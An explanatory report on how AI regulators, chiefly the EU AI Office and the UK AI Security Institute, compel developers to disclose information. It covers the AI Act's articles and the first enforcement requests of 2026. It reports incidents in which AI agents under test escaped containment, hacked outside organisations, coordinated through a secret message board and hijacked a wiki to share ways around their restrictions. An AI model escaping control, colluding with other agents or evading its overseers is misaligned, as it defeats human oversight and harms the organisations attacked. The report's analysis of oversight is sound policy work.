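# How AI regulators compel companies to hand over information, and what it has achieved

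## What are information-gathering powers, and why do AI overseers need them?

An information-gathering power is a legal power to make a company produce documents, answer questions, or give access to its staff, premises or systems, with a penalty for failing to comply. Tax inspectors and competition authorities have long used such powers. Some AI overseers got them from new AI laws, chiefly the European Union's AI Act. Others already had them under laws on personal data, vehicles or medical devices, which apply whatever technology a company uses.

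Overseers need these powers because most of the information they want is inside the company. Anyone can question a chatbot, but its replies do not show which texts and personal records the developer used to train the model, how the model scored on the developer's own safety tests, or how often it has gone wrong in use. Outsiders also cannot examine a model that the developer has finished but not released, although its staff may already be using it every day. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists weak controls on this in-house use among ten gaps in the country's AI rules.

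Incidents in the summer of 2026 suggest how much overseers depend on the accounts of the companies whose models misbehave. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models, during a hacking test, had exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In September Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament about a run of such incidents in *Artificial intelligence update*, citing reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own testing institute.

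### Why companies keep quiet

The company knows what information it holds and the overseer does not, which is called information asymmetry. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) analyses it as a strategic game between regulators and industry. The paper opens with a line from *Morton Salt*, a 1950 US Supreme Court case, about the power to get information from the people who are best able to give it and "most interested in not doing so".

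On their account, a regulator needs facts to establish that a problem exists, what causes it, which remedies are feasible and what each would cost. When Firestone tyres blew out on American roads, the road-safety agency could see a cluster of accidents for itself. But before it could write a rule, it also had to know how far heat, low pressure, bad design or the vehicles themselves were to blame, and much of the expertise on tyres was in the industry. An AI overseer often doesn't have even a cluster of accidents to show it that a problem exists.

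Firms readily share facts that make them look good, but they have reason to withhold facts that would bring costly rules and to overstate what a proposed rule would cost. They also have reason to keep each other quiet. Suppose five developers all know that a common safeguard fails. If one of them tells the regulator, the regulator learns that all five have the problem and can write a rule for the whole sector. The firm that talked may earn some goodwill, but the other four face the rule without that benefit. The industry therefore does best if everyone stays silent, and each firm has to worry that another will talk. Coglianese and colleagues expect the others to punish a "squealer", and they conclude that regulators can sometimes learn more through quiet, informal contact than in public proceedings, though they accept that this carries a risk of bias and capture.

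This theory is about incentives, mainly in the writing of rules, and does not measure how much firms conceal. It might also lead one to expect less openness than AI companies have shown, since OpenAI and Meta did publish embarrassing incidents. Perhaps they expected the news to come out anyway, or wanted credit for candour, but they still chose the timing and the wording. A compulsory demand takes that choice away. It may also ease the fear of retribution, because a company that had no choice has not betrayed anyone.

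### Who asks, and for what purpose

Three kinds of overseer demand information from AI companies. The first kind is AI offices, which enforce laws specifically about AI. The best known is the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is a company that develops a model and places it on the market under its own name. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

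Data-protection authorities enforce the law on personal data. They become involved with AI because developers train models on text about real people and chatbots take in whatever users type. Sector regulators oversee one trade or activity, and deal with AI when it is part of something else, such as a car, a medical scanner or a lending decision. This group includes online-safety regulators, who supervise internet services. A single developer can answer to all of these regulators at once, and each may be entitled to a different part of the same records.

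The purpose of a demand matters as much as who makes it. In a study, the overseer wants to understand a market or technology and doesn't suspect any particular company. The US Federal Trade Commission does this with 6(b) orders, which companies must still answer. In a compliance check, the overseer asks whether a company is meeting a specific duty, such as writing the safety documents that the law requires. In an investigation, the overseer suspects a breach. In the US, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which a court can enforce, and the case can end in a fine or an order to change the product.

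These purposes require different amounts of prior knowledge. An investigator has to start from a suspicion, and courts may reject a demand made in the hope of finding one as a "fishing expedition". Because overseers know less than the companies they oversee, they find it hard to form a well-founded suspicion. A study doesn't require one, so it suits an overseer who knows little, although framing good questions with little knowledge takes skill. Studies usually lead to a published report, which doesn't require anyone to change anything.

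### The forms the powers take

The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest. Strength here means how little the overseer has to take on trust.

| Form of power | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation duty: the company must write down and keep specified facts, whether or not anyone asks | What the company tested, what data it used, and when it knew of a problem | Anything outside the specified list; and the overseer may never read the file |
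| Filing before launch: the company must submit documents before release | Which products exist and what their makers claim for them | Later changes, and models that the company uses only in-house |
| Request for information: a written demand, usually with a deadline | Answers to the questions the overseer thought of | Records that nobody outside knew to ask about |
| Binding order with a penalty | The same answers, from a company that would otherwise stall | Partial answers that look complete |
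| Interview | Doubts and disagreements that staff never wrote down | Whatever the witness does not know or carefully avoids |
| On-site inspection | Original records and internal messages, before anyone tidies them | Data on servers elsewhere, and material the inspectors do not recognise |
| Model evaluation access: the overseer or its experts test the model | What the model does, whatever the paperwork claims | How it came to be that way, and behaviour the tests fail to provoke |
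| Monitor or expert at the firm | Everyday decisions over months, including ones no question would have reached | Matters outside the mandate; long contact can also soften a monitor |

The table's order is approximate. Most overseers start with a request and turn to a binding order when the answer is late or incomplete, often with a periodic penalty payment, a charge that grows each day until the company complies. An interview can be less useful than a good set of documents. Much of what is lower in the table depends on the documentation duty at the top, since a company cannot hand over a test result that it never recorded. For the same reason, an overseer may send a retention order, which forbids the company to delete specified documents, before it is ready to ask for them.

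Model evaluation access has no close equivalent in older kinds of supervision. Someone testing a model can put it in thousands of situations and record the results directly, whereas a bank inspector cannot run a copy of the bank to see what it does under stress. How much testers can learn depends on their level of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends standard terms for these levels. With black-box access, a tester can only send queries and read the replies. White-box access lets the tester examine the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Grey-box access lies somewhere between the two. Deeper access also does more damage if it leaks, because anyone who steals the weights has the model itself. RUSI recommends building secure ways to share access so that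 this risk does not prevent safety-critical testing.

### Access by agreement: the UK AI Security Institute

Depth of access and legal force are separate. A documentation duty is compulsory but gives only shallow access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that dates from November 2023, tests some of the world's most powerful models before release, which is near the strong end of the table, yet no law requires companies to allow this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through this voluntary access.

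Successive ministers have left the arrangement unchanged. An earlier plan for an AI bill would have turned the institute into an arm's-length public body, eWeek reported, but Britain still has no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, meaning in the hospital, bank or shop that deploys them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another minister gave much the same answer that October (Parallel Parliament), and in May 2026 a minister again pointed MPs to point-of-use rules (Westminster Brief). This approach leaves regulators with an information asymmetry, because a financial regulator can question a bank about its chatbot, but the bank does not hold the developer's training data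 or internal test results.

In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that the government had been working with the labs and with Washington to retain access, and that the institute's scientists were now testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Because the arrangement was voluntary, Britain had no legal right to access and relied on diplomacy to get it back.

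A legal right would seem to have helped only partly. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concedes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British law could still attach conditions to selling in Britain, but a company could respond by selling there later or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) emphasises this risk, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The UK figure fits this argument poorly, because those delays and withheld releases occurred while Britain had no power to demand a model.

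Some people who want AI legislation raise a different objection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues for a narrow bill on advanced AI but against making AISI a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. This fits the finding that firms talk more freely in informal settings. However, another body could hold the legal power to compel information while AISI continued its scientific work.

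The government has moved some way in that direction. In September it declined to support a private bill to ban work on "superintelligent" AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services and reporting cyber incidents. The stated aim, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, was to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith reads the clause far more broadly, as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, make developers test their models, and punish refusal. Even on that reading, the power reaches a developer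 only if an energy company or data centre uses its model, which makes the developer a critical supplier. It would therefore seem not to cover models that nobody outside the lab has used yet, which are the ones AISI most wants to see.

The committee's MPs were not satisfied either, and their report of 18 November still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety. The Commons considered the bill on 24 November, but it was not yet law at the start of December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gave 7 December as the date for the bill's return to the Lords. Until Parliament decides otherwise, AISI tests only the models that companies agree to show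 it.

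## What can the EU AI Office demand from an AI developer?

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office two sets of powers over a developer. The original Act covers general-purpose models, and in July 2026 EU lawmakers added powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. For a model, the AI Office can demand the weights but has no right to enter the developer's offices. Its powers over products allow it to enter the offices, question staff and order the company to keep its records.

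Formally, most of the powers over models belong to the European Commission, which must entrust the work to the AI Office under Article 88. Only the Commission can enforce the duties on model providers, so a national authority with questions about a model has to ask the Commission to act. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them a year later. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

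### What the developer must have on file

A regulator can most easily ask for information that the law already requires a company to keep. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, a provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI requires the documentation to cover at least the model's intended tasks, architecture and size; the training method and the reasons for the main design choices; where the data came from and how the company selected it; and the computing power and energy used in training. For the most capable models, the provider must add a detailed account of its evaluations and of any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

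The AI Office can therefore ask for this file without knowing anything about the model, and a company with nothing to send has already broken the law. But the file only has to describe the training data, not include any of it.

Article 55 puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. These providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model against theft. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, they must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office should therefore learn of a powerful model before the public does.

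Most of these providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, published in July 2025. PPC Land reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to it and Meta declined. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, a template for the Annex XI file. The form marks each entry as intended for the AI Office, national authorities, or companies that build on the model. Signatories promise to keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's launch, so an investigator can compare a company's current account with its earlier ones. Signatories with the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety report on each one by the time they release it, without waiting for a request.

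Developers can measure computing power and energy in different ways, so their files may be hard to compare. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to set common methods that make the figures comparable and verifiable. A developer that releases its model as free and open source doesn't have to give the AI Office this file unless the model carries systemic risk.

### Asking for more

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The article sets no minimum deadline and no limit on the number of questions. Lawyers may answer on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible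 for what they send.

The AI Office can request information without suspecting a breach, but each additional question must relate to one of the provider's duties, and a company may resist a question it considers unnecessary. The AI Office can ask more of a provider that must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can hardly argue that its safety tests, its staff's warnings or its incident records are irrelevant. A provider of a smaller model has few duties beyond documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data, so the AI Office has less to ask about.

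Before it sends a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. It can skip this step, but on its enforcement powers page the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. By December 2026 the AI Office had found such cases and sent its first requests. The preference for talks fits Coglianese and colleagues' expectation that firms tell a regulator more in quiet contact. The drawback is that the fines apply most clearly to answers to formal requests, and it is debatable whether the Commission could fine a company for a misleading remark in a dialogue.

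A request can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and warn it of systemic risks. If the panel gives good reasons, the Commission may ask a provider for information the panel needs for its work, provided that the access is necessary and proportionate. This lets the panel follow up a concern about a model before anyone alleges that the provider has broken a rule.

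### Testing the model and ordering changes

Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. To test for compliance, the AI Office must first have found the information it gathered under Article 91 insufficient. To investigate systemic risks from one of the most capable models, it may start testing without first requesting information, typically after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. It may request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software query the model) or other technical means, including source code.

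Under Article 93, the Commission can act on what the AI Office learns by requesting that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A recall has only to be necessary and appropriate, so the article does not require an evaluation first, though the drafters may have assumed there would be one. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers its own remedies during a dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

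The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The same maximum applies to breaking a duty, ignoring a request for information, giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, refusing access to the model, and ignoring a requested measure. To impose a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings, hear its reply, and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

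### How far access goes

Article 92 did not specify what "appropriate technical means" would include, and the Commission had to write detailed rules. It published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April, and adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, on 20 July. The regulation came into force on 10 August.

Under the regulation, the Commission decides what access it needs for each evaluation and sets the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for source code, the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. It can also ask for every level of access the provider gives its own employees. It can specify how fast the model must respond, which stops a company from granting access too slow for useful testing. It can require the provider to switch off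 logging of the testers' activity, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation.

Industry objected to much of this in the draft. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer and internet companies, called the access unlimited and "clearly disproportionate" in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). It wanted API access to be the normal method and model access only a last resort. Article 92 partly supports the last-resort argument, since it makes testing a fallback for compliance checks but not for investigations of systemic risk. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association quoted by PPC Land, complained that employee-level access means something different at every company.

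By contrast, Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. He argued that tests through an API do not reveal some systemic risks, and that a written list would prevent long court battles over what the Commission may see.

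The final text requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, which is close to what AI & Partners had proposed. But CCIA Europe had also complained that the list seemed open-ended, and the Commission responded by making the open-endedness explicit. The text says that access may include, and "is not limited to", everything that employees have. A company that gives its own staff little access therefore can't use that to limit access for the evaluation.

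The dispute over logging is harder to settle. Uuk worried that a provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies use logs to detect intruders, and that Article 55 itself requires strong cybersecurity for the most capable models. Both points seem right, and they conflict most when testers have the weights, because secrecy and security matter most then. CCIA Europe suggested testing in a controlled environment that keeps logs under confidentiality commitments. The Commission kept its power to order providers to disable logging, but made one small concession by cutting "and remove" from the draft's "disable and remove".

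### Interim measures and deadlines

The Commission also gave itself the power to order interim measures before it has proved a breach. If a model poses an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission may order such measures on a preliminary finding of a breach, including keeping the model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no authority to create this power, because the AI Act and EU product-safety law allow such orders against AI systems but not against general-purpose models, and detailed rules cannot add powers that the Act lacks. It added that the draft gave providers no right to be heard before an order, and that an order might be unworkable for open-source models, which people may already have downloaded.

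Uuk supported interim measures as a precaution, because failures in one model can spread quickly to every product that uses it. He wanted the power to apply after proceedings open as well as before. The final text still limits it to the period before proceedings open and gives no specific right to a hearing. The industry's best objection seems to be the legal one. The Act requires the Commission to write "procedural safeguards" for cases that may end in a fine, and an order to take a model off the market is hard to describe as a safeguard. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it request a withdrawal, so the regulation only makes the timing explicit. A company that receives such an order will probably take the question to the Court of Justice.

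On procedure, the industry did better:

| Matter | Draft of March 2026 | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days; CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or two months in complex cases |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages, plus evidence in annexes | Unchanged |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | By a formal decision, for example if the company gave misleading information |
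| Outside experts' independence | Check of contracts with the provider over the previous 12 months | Check over at least 12 months, plus a declaration of interests |
| Provider's say over the expert | No formal way to object | The provider may send reasoned observations, and the Commission may dismiss the expert |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open | Unchanged |

The final text leaves out much of what Uuk asked for. He wanted testers to have the model both with and without its safeguards, since safeguards can hide a capability that matters if someone removes them. The text does not mention the version without safeguards, although its open-ended list could cover it. The Commission also did not adopt his requests for a public summary of each evaluation, a minimum testing period based on the model's risk, and confidentiality for companies that complain about a developer whose model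 they depend on.

The regulation also gives the Commission five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years unless the case goes to court. If the AI Office sends a request in the fourth year after a breach, it has until the ninth to decide on a fine, even if the answer to the request is useless.

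Uuk's other main criticism concerned periodic penalty payments, or daily charges. Article 101 mentions them and the draft regulation gave them a limitation period, but neither specified when the Commission may impose them or how high they may be. He argued that a single fine may do little to speed up a company that is still refusing to comply. The final regulation doesn't specify these things either. Parliament and the member states wrote such rules that same summer, but for AI products.

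### The developer's own products

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises products that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. National authorities still supervise some sensitive fields, including medical devices and other regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and AI from police, border agencies and financial institutions.

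Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a national product-safety authority, which under older EU law include buying a product under a cover identity and taking it apart. It can use these powers before it opens an investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. A company can decline to answer a "simple request" for information, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the AI Office issues a formal decision requiring the information, the company must comply. The AI Office can also inspect premises, copy records, seal rooms, and ask staff for explanations on the spot. If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the AI Office, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a warrant, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's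 case file.

The AI Office may also issue a retention order, make a company explain how its system works, and recover its costs from a company that has broken the rules. Under Article 75b it can make a company's commitments binding, as it can for models. Article 75c covers findings of non-compliance and penalties. Article 75d gives companies access to the case file and requires the AI Office to publish its decisions.

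Article 75c also contains rules on daily charges, which the model provisions lack. The AI Office may charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to answer a formal request, submit to an inspection or carry out an order. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. At that rate, the charges would equal a fine of 3% of yearly turnover after 219 days.

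| | The model | The developer's product |
|---|---|---|
| Written demand | Fine for ignoring it | Fine only for ignoring a formal decision |
| Offices and staff | No right to enter or to question staff | Entry to premises in the EU, questions to staff, copies of records |
| Order to keep records | No | Yes |
| Highest fine for a false answer | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
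| Daily charge | Mentioned, with no rules | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Publication of decisions | No duty | Compulsory |

The AI Office's stronger powers over products may also help it oversee models. It can use what it collects under Article 75a for any purpose of the AI Act, which seems to include checking whether the model behind a product meets its own duties. But inspectors need a reason that concerns the product, and they can enter only premises in the EU, so for a Californian developer they might have access only to a sales office and a legal team. The Commission also enforces the EU's law on online platforms, but according to the Omnibus's preamble, officials can transfer information between cases under the two laws only if the company agrees.

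So far the AI Office has few product duties to enforce. Since 2 December 2026, these have included a ban on systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The public can complain to the AI Office about products, but its form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, as PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reported. Only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain about it.

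### National authorities and high-risk systems

For most other AI products, the power to demand information belongs to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products already on sale. Under the AI Act, they mainly oversee high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a medical device. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, though a separate authority may do this for banks or the police (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

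Under Article 74, providers must give these authorities full access, remotely where appropriate, to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to train, validate and test it. For a general-purpose model, the standing duty to the AI Office covers only a description of the data. To obtain source code, an authority must give reasons, show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the rules, and have exhausted the other checks or found them insufficient.

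If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office must then enforce access and pass on whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. British regulators have no comparable way to get information from a developer.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, have their own right to information under Article 77. Since the Omnibus, they exercise it by applying to the market surveillance authority, which must share what it has and, where necessary, obtain the rest from the company without undue delay. This spares companies duplicate demands but makes these bodies depend on how quickly another office acts. The bodies keep their powers under other laws, including any right to question a company directly.

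Most of these national powers have little to apply to yet. The duties on high-risk systems, including the duty to write the documentation, were due to apply from August 2026. Because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, the Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities use it, in which case it must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling hiring software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have to produce the documents that Article 74 entitles an authority to read. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk after all must still write down why, and a national authority can ask to see that assessment.

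## What happened when the AI Office first used its powers?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In the autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. By early December it was still assessing their answers and had not opened formal proceedings against any company.

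### The August requests

The AI Office had few people for the job. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. The Office could also call on the scientific panel's 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, whom the Commission introduced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

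The recipients got a document titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office had been very cooperative until August. Now it expected providers to have used the preparation time to work out whether their models counted as general-purpose and whether they carried systemic risk, write the documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code of Practice or find another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

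The word "simple" may have misled some of them. Under the EU's new rules for AI products, a company can decline a simple request without a fine. Article 91, which covers models, has no request of this kind, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores its first request. In practice, the Commission seems to have planned to ask twice before imposing a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can send a second request to a company that does not answer, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

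Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv on 26 August that the requests had two parts. One part, on safety and security, went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. The Commission asked how they protect their models and buildings to stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release.

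In the other strand, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The AI Act requires every provider to publish a summary of the material it used for training, and many had published a thin one or none. The letters went to developers that had not published the summary or had not answered the AI Office's earlier informal questions about copyright.

In both strands, a company that had been talking to the AI Office was less likely to get a formal demand. Virkkunen said the Commission had not sent the security questions to every provider because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them for months. This makes sense for a small office, which has no reason to demand information it already has, and it gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But it makes the list of recipients hard to interpret, because a company may be missing from it either because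 its safety work is good or because it responds promptly to the office. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they were among them.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) presented the requests to "dozens" of companies as a response to the summer's hacking incidents, but according to Euractiv, most of those companies were answering questions about copyright. In early August, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, had told Euronews (2026) that enforcement should not be "headline-driven" and that the Commission should not spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control. On Euractiv's account, the first round of requests was not limited to those risks.

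### What the companies had disclosed

The later requests dealt much more with incidents in the news. OpenAI had announced the hack of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had then admitted that a model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act.

In late August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, in which, according to Fortune (2026), it disclosed that it had not known of the breach until a week after it happened. In a separate report, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, examined how the agents had used a secret message board to coordinate the attack. A duty to report serious incidents doesn't help much until the company notices the incident.

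Another case, with a clearer European connection, emerged in early September. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language programming wiki in May and made more than 15,000 edits to share tactics and ways around their restrictions. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, citing Reuters, added that OpenAI officials had learnt of the episode weeks before it became public.

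On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not tell reporters when. Fortune (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. Those deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, while Article 55 requires only a report "without undue delay". Without the date, nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether OpenAI reported soon after it found out, in which case the system worked but the public didn't hear about it, or only after the press coverage. In the second case, OpenAI may have broken the rule, and the Commission may have learnt of an attack on a European website from journalists.

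### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel about models that had escaped control. The Commission's published agenda also included AI that improves itself and whether developers can still monitor what their models do. The same day, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had previously confirmed only the number of recipients. Virkkunen named the two companies in an interview with news agencies, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that she said several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

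Euronews reported the reason a few days later. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. If so, this is the first known case in which the Commission's preferred method of talking first was not enough. The formal requests also exposed the companies to a fine for a misleading answer.

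The sources disagree about when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg put them in October. But Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that the first requests had already gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She said one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 14 October, in Dublin, she listed the topics as security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, the same topics as the August security strand.

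The Commission's account, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026), adds that the panel had contributed questions to the requests to the two companies since the meeting of 9 October. These accounts are easiest to reconcile if there were at least two rounds of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic would have received general questions about security by early October, perhaps as early as August, and then specific questions about the incidents, with the panel's help. A November report by the news site Rapporteur that the Commission had asked both companies for *additional* information fits this reading. This is still a reconstruction, because the Commission's account gives no dates for the individual requests.

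The content of the later questions is better established. The AI Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and safety and security practices. According to Rapporteur, as summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

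The first of these questions is the most demanding because it requires the companies to list incidents that the AI Office may never have heard of. The wiki had shown that months could pass between an incident and its disclosure. The question about monitoring matters because, if developers find it harder to see what their own agents are doing, even an honest list of every incident they know about may be incomplete.

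| Matter | Confirmed by the Commission or Virkkunen | Only reported |
|---|---|---|
| August requests | More than 30 companies; some developers of the most advanced models among the recipients | Most recipients' names |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Both received requests and have replied | The AI Office first judged their voluntary documents insufficient |
| Chinese companies | Several received requests | Which ones |
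| Dates for OpenAI and Anthropic | Requests sent by 9 October; panel added questions after that | Whether either company was in the August round |
| Formal proceedings | None; the Commission has "only sent requests for information" | Possible opening in December 2026 or January 2027 |

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A Commission spokesperson replied that it was still assessing the companies' answers. Formal proceedings would be a step towards a fine.

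Others want the Commission to move faster. In a letter to EU leaders, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked it to follow its information requests with every other power the Act gives it, from model evaluations to fines and removal of models from the market. The Commission could reasonably want to finish reading the answers first, but if they are inadequate, it would be entitled to start testing the models for compliance.

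### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during a test?

The AI Office may have a bigger problem than incomplete answers. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" on AI that a company has not yet placed on the market or put into service, and both companies' models broke out during testing. Lawyers quoted in October concluded that the Act does not cover the incidents. Their reading follows the exemption's plain wording, since OpenAI's models were unreleased when they attacked Hugging Face and escaping from a laboratory does not place a model on the market.

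If the Act does not apply to testing, the consequences would go beyond fines. Each question in a request must relate to compliance with the Act, so a company could argue that it owes no answers about a test that went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic did answer, and OpenAI filed incident reports. They may have answered without accepting that the Act applies, since answering is easier than a public fight over jurisdiction and leaves them free to raise the point later.

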